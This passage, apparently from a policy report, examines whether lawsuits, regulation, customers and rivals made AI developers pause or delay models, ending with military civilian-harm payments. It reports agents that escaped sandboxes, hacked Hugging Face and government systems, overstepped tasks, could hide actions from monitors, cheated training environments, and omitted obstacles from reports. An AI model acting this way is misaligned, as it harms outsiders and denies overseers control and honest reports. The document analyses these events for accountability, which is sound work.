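The lawsuits probably changed Character.AI's product. In autumn 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This counts as withholding a feature, but teenagers had already used it for years. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy and blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It had also struggled to earn money, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Character.AI is not a frontier developer, and OpenAI or Google could survive a far larger bill.

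The best-known case against OpenAI is Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents accuse OpenAI of designing a defective product, failing to warn them of known dangers and putting profit ahead of children's safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It blames his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms prohibit users from asking about self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*), and it says he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT.

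At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge brought Raine and about a dozen similar cases together, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The order lets one judge handle shared evidence and legal questions, but it doesn't decide who is right. The cases concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, an account from lawyers who represent some of the plaintiffs. OpenAI reportedly squeezed that model's launch tests into about a week.

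When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, the families still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. OpenAI had released GPT-4o more than two and a half years earlier and has released several newer models since. Even a large award would therefore come too late to affect the decisions that the families complain about, though it could affect later ones.

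In response to the Raine case, OpenAI introduced parental controls and, according to Thubron, stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. It does not appear to have delayed a model release because of the lawsuits.

### Claims by third parties

Someone who never used a chatbot has a harder time holding its developer responsible, because a court must first decide whether the developer owed that person a duty of care. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for both estates say that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge rejected the argument that the claim by Soelberg's estate should be dismissed because Adams's estate was already suing in a state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked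 murder-suicide*. He reasoned that encouraging a man to harm himself and encouraging him to harm someone else might be separate failures.

Victims of mass shootings have also sued OpenAI. In California, psychotherapists may have to act when a patient makes a credible threat against someone. In November 2026, OpenAI told a federal court that this standard should not apply to it in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A week later, it asked a Florida court to dismiss claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

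OpenAI has a respectable argument against a duty to report every apparent threat, which could flood the police with false alarms and expose private conversations. A therapist knows a few dozen patients, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction or say violent things they don't mean. But if OpenAI wins, one of the few ways to make a developer pay for harm to third parties will apply in fewer cases. In the simple release game, a company would wait for a test only if it bore at least 15% of that harm.

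### States that want to halt development

State governments can sue without an individual victim willing to spend years in court. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, falsely describing ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and hurrying from one release to the next with too little safety testing. A court that accepted the claim about hurried releases would be punishing OpenAI for something very close to racing.

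The states also question whether OpenAI can control its AI systems. Their complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Iowa's includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. This is unusual because the victim of that attack was neither a child nor a ChatGPT customer.

Such suits can become expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion to settle claims by 47 states that its social networks had addicted teenagers (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). That is as much as Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Meta also had to change Instagram and Facebook. But by then it had sold advertising on both networks for more than a decade. An AI developer might accept a similar bill in the distant future if it expected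 to dominate the market until then.

A court order could restrain a developer more directly than damages. The eight states want judges to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida sued in June, and in September it asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In November, several non-profit groups asked a California court to halt the most advanced work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

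These are the only requests in the lawsuits that would directly slow the development race. Granting them would be difficult, because a judge would have to decide what counts as adequate oversight or alignment without a statute that defines either. Florida's motion was still pending in November. OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models, but the timing doesn't prove that the motion caused the pause.

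### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. The directive defines software, including AI, as a product, whether a person installs it or uses it over the internet, which settles the question that the judge in Garcia had to consider. The main exception is free, open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

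Victims must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the damage once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. The presumption could help people suing over a neural network that even its maker doesn't fully understand.

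Only individuals can claim, and only for these kinds of loss:

- death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner uses it for work.

The online shop with the wrecked ordering system gets nothing under the directive because it is a business. A photographer whose laptop fails because of a faulty agent might recover the cost of the laptop if she also uses it at home, but not the value of her clients' pictures. Someone who is defamed by a chatbot, or who loses money on its financial advice, has to rely on laws other than the directive.

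A developer can't exclude or cap this liability by contract, and it remains responsible for defects it introduces in later updates. But it can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Developers may use this defence often, because so little is known about why large models fail. The defence could also discourage them from skipping known tests, because it doesn't cover faults that an available test would have found.

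The directive gives developers a reason to prevent physical and psychological harm to people in Europe, including people who never used the product. It gives them much less reason to prevent the failures that business buyers complain about. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

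### Rules on reliability and rules on disclosure

Regulators can set requirements before anyone is harmed, whereas courts award damages afterward. The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal demand for reliable and controllable AI. It requires systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit decisions, to be appropriately accurate and robust. A person must also be able to oversee these systems and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control.

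An amending law postponed those duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties also fall mainly on the company that supplies the finished system. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on Claude, it would have to show that the tool is accurate enough. The firm may then ask Anthropic for a more reliable model, so the rule would affect the developer through a customer's demands.

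The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested each model. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or have it withdrawn.

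Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release. Many have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories to its safety chapter agree not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can release a dangerous model and still comply by reporting on it honestly.

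Disclosure can still create some pressure, because a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its plan required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the plan. Developers can avoid such disputes by promising less in their plans.

New York came closer to restricting releases. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

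The federal government has relied on investigations and promises. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

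A day earlier, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor who found something alarming might persuade a board to postpone a release, and the accord could embarrass a board that ignored the warning.

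### Are the fines large enough?

The table compares the largest fines with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which came in at about $127,000 a minute.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | Largest fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 8 to 24 minutes |
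| EU rules for general-purpose models | Disclosure; risk reduction for the most powerful models | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Reliability and control | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | None | None |

A $1 million fine is far less than the $168 million that Anthropic would lose from the three-month delay assumed in the insurance example, and fines would match that loss only if a state found well over a hundred violations. The company may care more about the bad publicity, or about how a plaintiff's lawyer could use an official finding against it.

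The European fine is large enough to matter. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $67.2 billion, and a fine of 3% of that would be about $2 billion. A one-in-ten chance of such a fine would cost it about $200 million on average, slightly more than the assumed delay would. The Commission uses the previous year's revenue, so the fine would be smaller for a company that is growing fast. But the Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer under these powers yet, and developers may think the chance is much lower than one in ten.

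European rules have delayed AI products, although most concerned privacy or competition. Google postponed Bard's EU launch in June 2023 after Ireland's privacy regulator said it had not received enough information, and released Bard there a month later. Meta held back its assistant in Europe in 2024 after the same regulator objected to the company's plans to train AI on users' posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple kept its new AI features off European iPhones for months because of a dispute over competition law.

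These companies delayed releases because of legal pressure, so they showed restraint in the sense used here. But they sold the same products elsewhere in the meantime, and the regulators were not asking for more reliable answers. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that the AI Act's safety rules, SB 53 or the RAISE Act delayed a model. A developer might still have quietly added tests to avoid having to report a poor result.

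### Why aircraft makers are more careful

Aviation companies compete fiercely, yet they have been slow to let AI control anything that could crash an aircraft. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) found little sign of a race to the bottom in the industry. Regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, its maker faces heavy liability if it crashes, and crashes are widely reported.

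To certify an airliner, American and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy it to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 90 million hours in 30 years. At that rate, the fleet would have about a 9% chance of suffering a given failure at least once. Nobody can prove such a low rate by flying prototypes, so engineers have to show that no single fault can cause the disaster and trace each safety requirement through the software that meets it. They can't easily do this for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data.

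The Boeing 737 MAX is the strongest evidence that these protections can fail. Boeing launched it in 2011, soon after Airbus began winning orders for a more fuel-efficient rival. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required that training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor.

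Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The airlines' demands as buyers had made matters worse, because the airlines saw the cost of training more clearly than the danger of MCAS. They kept flying the aircraft after the first crash.

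After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and American airlines could not carry passengers on it for more than 20 months. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. This included about $1.8 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal fine of $244 million. The grounding cost Boeing far more than the fine because it couldn't deliver the aircraft it was building.

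The FAA intervened again in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. It limited Boeing to building 38 of the aircraft a month and didn't raise the limit until October 2025, although airlines were waiting for thousands of them. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw an AI model is the nearest equivalent that frontier developers face. That power covers sales in Europe, so a developer could keep using a withdrawn model elsewhere to build its successor.

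## What made OpenAI and Anthropic pause work in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026, and OpenAI also delayed one model and cancelled another. Nearly all the reasons they gave concerned keeping control of their models. Neither company attributed a training pause to customers, insurers or a regulator's order. Demand for reliability probably mattered most when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it thought was not good enough at staying within its instructions or reporting its actions to users.

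### The incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release (OpenAI, 2026), so no customer was using it.

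In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes most of the weeks in which OpenAI missed the signs.

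OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a mistake in an outside tester's set-up, which left Claude with internet access although its instructions said it had none. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. The company also calls them reckless, because they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

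Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, found similar behaviour. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents took real actions without permission in 10 of its 122 test runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. The institute had made some of the tasks difficult or impossible to complete as intended, and some agents looked for another way when they got stuck.

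On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was researching government health spending in Australia got into a Medicare statistics service and three other government systems. The statistics service holds aggregate figures, and the government keeps individual patients' claims elsewhere. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

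### OpenAI's summer pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

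OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two main reasons for the slowdown. One was the attack, and the other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

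OpenAI slowed the development of Astra because of the cyber capabilities the model might have, before it had caused any harm. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown, and that this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

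Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products and smaller training runs continued during the pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of its size. The new monitoring may cost more in the long run, because it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. OpenAI can buy more chips to cover this or accept slower research.

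On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run, and on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra. The run was for future versions of Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), so the hold delayed the next model more than the one OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's own development and release. It had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much longer customers waited as a result. At launch, OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

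### What Anthropic suspended

After its own incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. Pausing evaluations doesn't by itself slow development, and a company that then released a model without those tests would be racing. Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the paused training had resumed, with software that monitors for escape attempts and can block them.

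Anthropic had already slowed some work before anyone knew of the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which was learning to please an imaginary reviewer. In April it froze all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for about a month, because its staff were producing new environments faster than they could check them. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and fixed those before using them again.

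That spring Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its product teams stopped developing most new features, so customers presumably got some of them later. Business buyers may have had some influence, since reliability was one of the three areas, but Anthropic attributes the change mainly to its growing exposure to attack. Mythos was valuable enough that skilled hackers would want to steal it, and employees were using far more autonomous agents than the company's existing security could handle.

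### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's stricter controls failed within weeks. On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI said none had found a route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

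OpenAI fixed the flaws and, on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, resumed training with the models cut off from the internet. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers told The Straits Times that they had not verified this.

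In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. UA.News reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science the model did not meet the company's requirements for keeping to its task, getting permission for its actions and communicating with the user.

OpenAI still sold related models after the cancellation. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that operates desktop software. Terra also meets the Critical threshold for cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). But OpenAI says Terra is better than its predecessor at staying in scope and admitting problems.

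OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra than they would have under the October plan, and they never got GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.2 omits obstacles from its reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and in early tests it was worse at resisting attempts to get round its rules, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI said it had adjusted the model's refusals and was investigating the omissions. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because that model communicated poorly with users. GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, but OpenAI was willing to release it with a known fault of the same general kind.

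The table places the responses on the five-step scale.

| Response | How long it lasted | Step | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to training environments, April | About a month | Slower development, in part | Faulty tasks that rewarded cheating |
| Anthropic's halt to most new product features, spring | Until early summer for most teams | Delayed release | Growing exposure to attack |
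| OpenAI's pause in training models for release, summer | Two weeks | Slower development | Better containment and monitoring |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | Until 28 August | Slower development | More evidence that the safeguards worked |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Delayed release, then restricted access | The model's ability to attack computers |
| Anthropic's suspended cyber evaluations | Over by 31 August | None, unless a release had to wait for them | Weak test environments |
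| Anthropic's pause in riskier training | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Slower development | Better monitoring |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September | 11 days | Slower development | A model had reached the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced on 17 November | Cancelled release | Overstepping its task and communicating poorly |

### Which pressures mattered

Fear of losing control is the best-documented cause. Both companies cite it in their own accounts, and the work they stopped fits it closely. OpenAI first stopped the tasks in which a model could run code or reach the internet, as it would if it feared another escape. A company worried only about its image could have paused something more visible and less useful to its research.

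The developers were also protecting themselves. The agents broke into OpenAI's own network as well as Hugging Face's, and Anthropic lists the danger that its models might hack their way out of its systems. A developer that uses powerful agents for its own research risks being harmed by them, much as an army risks being harmed by a weapon it fields near its own troops. OpenAI also behaved somewhat like the Army did with the Patriot, in that it had earlier signs of trouble but imposed its strictest limits only after serious harm.

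Customers had less to fear from these incidents. The models involved in the Hugging Face attack were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on the products it was then selling would have prevented the attack. OpenAI also warned that its new precautions might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, and GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the security work that OpenAI permits. Many customers would probably have preferred fewer precautions.

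The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is different, because a business that gives an agent access to its accounts obviously wants the agent to ask permission and report honestly. OpenAI evidently thinks customers care about this. When it announced GPT-6 Astra, it told customers they could delegate tasks with greater confidence and advertised a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had also promised, after the sycophantic update of 2025, to let problems with reliability or deception block a launch. It may have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it expected customers to be unhappy with the model, but no customer is known to have asked for the cancellation.

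Customers' complaints might also help to prevent escapes indirectly, if the behaviour they complain about and the escapes are caused by the same faults in training. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy the grader. Neither the original model nor the company's released models behaved as badly. Customers who object when a coding agent fakes a passing test may therefore be objecting to an early form of much more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour, though.

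Regulators seem to have had a smaller and mostly indirect effect. An official told Axios that OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House about the Astra delay. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy, though California's SB 53, which carries small fines, may have made it slightly harder to disregard. Politicians were also discussing tougher measures, such as an AI Kill Switch Act described by Rep. Lieu's office, and the FTC was investigating both companies. OpenAI might have hoped that visible caution would prevent new laws, but that is an inference.

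Plans to list on the stock market could have encouraged the companies either to pause or to keep racing. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus on 1 June, before it knew of the July incidents. While officials reviewed the filing, it had a reason to avoid another scandal, but also a reason to show investors fast growth and a leading model. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that the AI's abilities could outpace safety. OpenAI, which has put off its own listing until next year, released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to start trading, although there is no evidence that Anthropic's listing determined the release date.

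Employees may have had some influence, since both companies depend on researchers who could easily find other jobs. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter that summer asking for more coordination on the pace of AI. The letter concerned the whole industry, so it doesn't directly explain why Anthropic paused its own training. Neither company mentions an insurer in its account, and the insurance available was too limited to give insurers much influence.

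Some critics suspect that caution is partly marketing. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at a research institute critical of the industry, said this suited the company's "safety first" image and made its claims harder for outsiders to check, according to AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. The objection is fair for a model that outsiders can't test, but it fits the summer pauses less well, because both companies had to admit embarrassing failures to explain why they had paused.

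### Did rivals slow down?

OpenAI's failure led Anthropic to stop some work. Anthropic discovered its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it then suspended evaluations and training. It paused because its own systems posed the same danger, not simply to match OpenAI.

Companies kept competing on releases during OpenAI's second pause. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, and SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 in the same weeks. Google showed some caution by restricting access to Argon, which was still in its evaluation period in late October, according to thezvi. The companies had probably finished training these models before OpenAI paused, so the launches can't show whether OpenAI's rivals slowed their research.

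OpenAI kept competing on price and performance after the pause. Infobae reported that GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI promoted the new model as a new standard for professional work in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Customers appear to have rewarded developers more for good models than for delaying releases. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to the quality of its models, since users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. He doesn't suggest that customers were punishing Anthropic for its incidents, and OpenAI had worse ones. GPT-6 Astra succeeded despite its delay, so a developer can apparently delay a good enough model by a few weeks without losing many customers.

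### Calls for a common pace

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy once committed it unilaterally not to train a more powerful model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards would be adequate. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only if it considers itself the leader and thinks the risk of a catastrophe is significant, according to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which summarises a report by TIME. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

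The change can reasonably be defended, because if a developer in second place stops, the leader continues and the world may be no safer. But if three companies are nearly level and each believes that another is slightly ahead, a promise with this condition would not oblige any of them to delay. Anthropic did pause some training that summer without the old pledge, though only for the riskiest work and for a matter of weeks.

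In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus treats the rest of the plan as something the whole industry must do together. The White House accord that both companies signed in September provides for outside auditors but sets no common pace.

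ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His position is close to the restraint hypothesis because it assumes that each company already has enough reason to delay a model that isn't ready.

If customers rewarded waiting generously, Anthropic and OpenAI would have little need for an agreement. Suppose a developer that spends an extra month testing loses $300 million in sales to a rival that doesn't wait, but gains $100 million in business from cautious customers. Waiting alone costs it $200 million. If the rival waits too, neither loses customers to the other, and both can afford the extra testing. If cautious customers were worth $400 million, each developer would test for another month whatever the other did.

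The calls for coordination therefore suggest that the companies expect to lose out if they wait alone for long. A leading company might also favour common rules because they would hold back newer rivals, or because it fears the backlash from a careless competitor's accident. Another possibility is that customers reward testing for everyday faults but not the much longer work of making a catastrophe less likely, in which case the companies could want an agreement only for the longer work.

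Anthropic wants any agreement to be lawful and verifiable. Competitors that agree to hold back products could presumably break competition law, and they can't easily tell whether a rival is secretly training a model. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused training for only weeks at a time. Either company would find it much harder to pause alone for a year, because customers could switch to a rival's better model while the company kept paying for computing power.

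## Do commercial harms fall on outsiders as civilian harms do in war?

Commercial AI can harm people who never chose to use it, much as war harms civilians, and in both cases the decision-makers may face few consequences. But third parties have more ways to hold an AI company accountable than civilians in a war zone have to hold a military accountable. Some can sue, some are influential companies or governments, and some are harmed by the same faults that annoy paying customers, so pressure from those customers can help them too.

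The table compares who pays for these harms. It does not imply that they are equally grave, since most commercial failures kill nobody.

| Who suffers the loss | What they may lose | Can they refuse the risk? | Can they claim compensation? | Does the decision-maker feel the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military's own troops | Life or health | Rarely, once they have enlisted | They receive benefits but usually can't sue | Yes, because the military needs them |
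| Business buyers and users | Money, data or time, and sometimes health | Usually, though employees may have no choice | Buyers can claim within the limits of their contract, and users can sue | Yes, if they cancel or sue |
| Civilians in a war zone | Life, family or home | No, unless they can flee | Seldom by right, though a commander may offer a payment | Only through law, politics or setbacks in the war |
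| Third parties | Privacy, reputation, money or security, and occasionally life | No | They can sue if they can prove who caused the harm | Only if a court, a regulator or public anger makes it pay |

The analogy between troops and buyers is imperfect. An army whose weapon kills its crew loses its own soldiers, whereas a developer whose agent deletes a customer's database loses, at most, a customer. Demand for reliability should therefore restrain a developer less than it restrains an army.

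Like a military commander, a business buyer decides where to use an agent and may put outsiders at risk for its own benefit. Those outsiders are then exposed to the decisions of both the developer and the buyer, each of which can blame the other.

### What the US military pays civilians

The Foreign Claims Act lets the US military compensate people abroad for harm from its noncombat activities. A claims commission can pay up to $100,000 for damaged property, an injury or a death, according to GovInfo's *§ 2734. Property loss; personal injury or death*. The Act excludes harm that results directly or indirectly from US forces' acts in combat, so a farmer's family can claim if an army truck on its way to collect food kills him, but not if a missile aimed at a nearby building does.

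LegalFix's *§ 2734. Property loss; personal injury or death* sets out a partial exception for accidents and malfunctions of military aircraft. The family might receive something if an engine failed and the aircraft crashed into their house on its way to a mission, but they would have no claim if it bombed the wrong house without malfunctioning.

A commander may offer a condolence payment for a death in combat, but nobody has a right to one. *An Examination of U.S. Military Payments to Civilians Harmed During Conflict* (Gluck, 2020) describes the Pentagon's interim rules, under which the payments are supposed to win local support where US forces operate, not to compensate victims or admit a legal duty. Recipients must be friendly to the United States, and residents of countries fighting it are excluded. A family in a city that US forces only bomb from the air is less likely to receive money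 than a family living near US troops, even if the first family has lost more.

From 2015 to 2019 the military made 1,580 such payments, worth just under $4.9 million in total, or about $3,100 each. All but six went to people in Afghanistan. Some were for damaged property, and others went to the families of people killed by the enemy while supporting US or allied forces, so the average is not what the military paid for a civilian's death. In 2019 it made 611 payments, worth $1.54 million by Gluck's count and $1.64 million according to Defense One (2020).

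Congress authorised $3 million for 2020, but the Pentagon paid nobody and said it would return the money to the Treasury, according to Stars and Stripes' *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon over its annual civilian casualty report* (2021). It made one payment in 2021 and none in 2022. A lack of victims can't fully explain this because, as Just Security points out, many survivors had asked for payments for injuries or losses that the military had already confirmed.

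In 2019 Congress gave $17.5 million to two aid programmes for war victims in Afghanistan and Iraq, more than ten times what the military paid that year. But the money came from USAID, the civilian aid agency, so it did not reduce the budget of a commander whose forces had killed someone.

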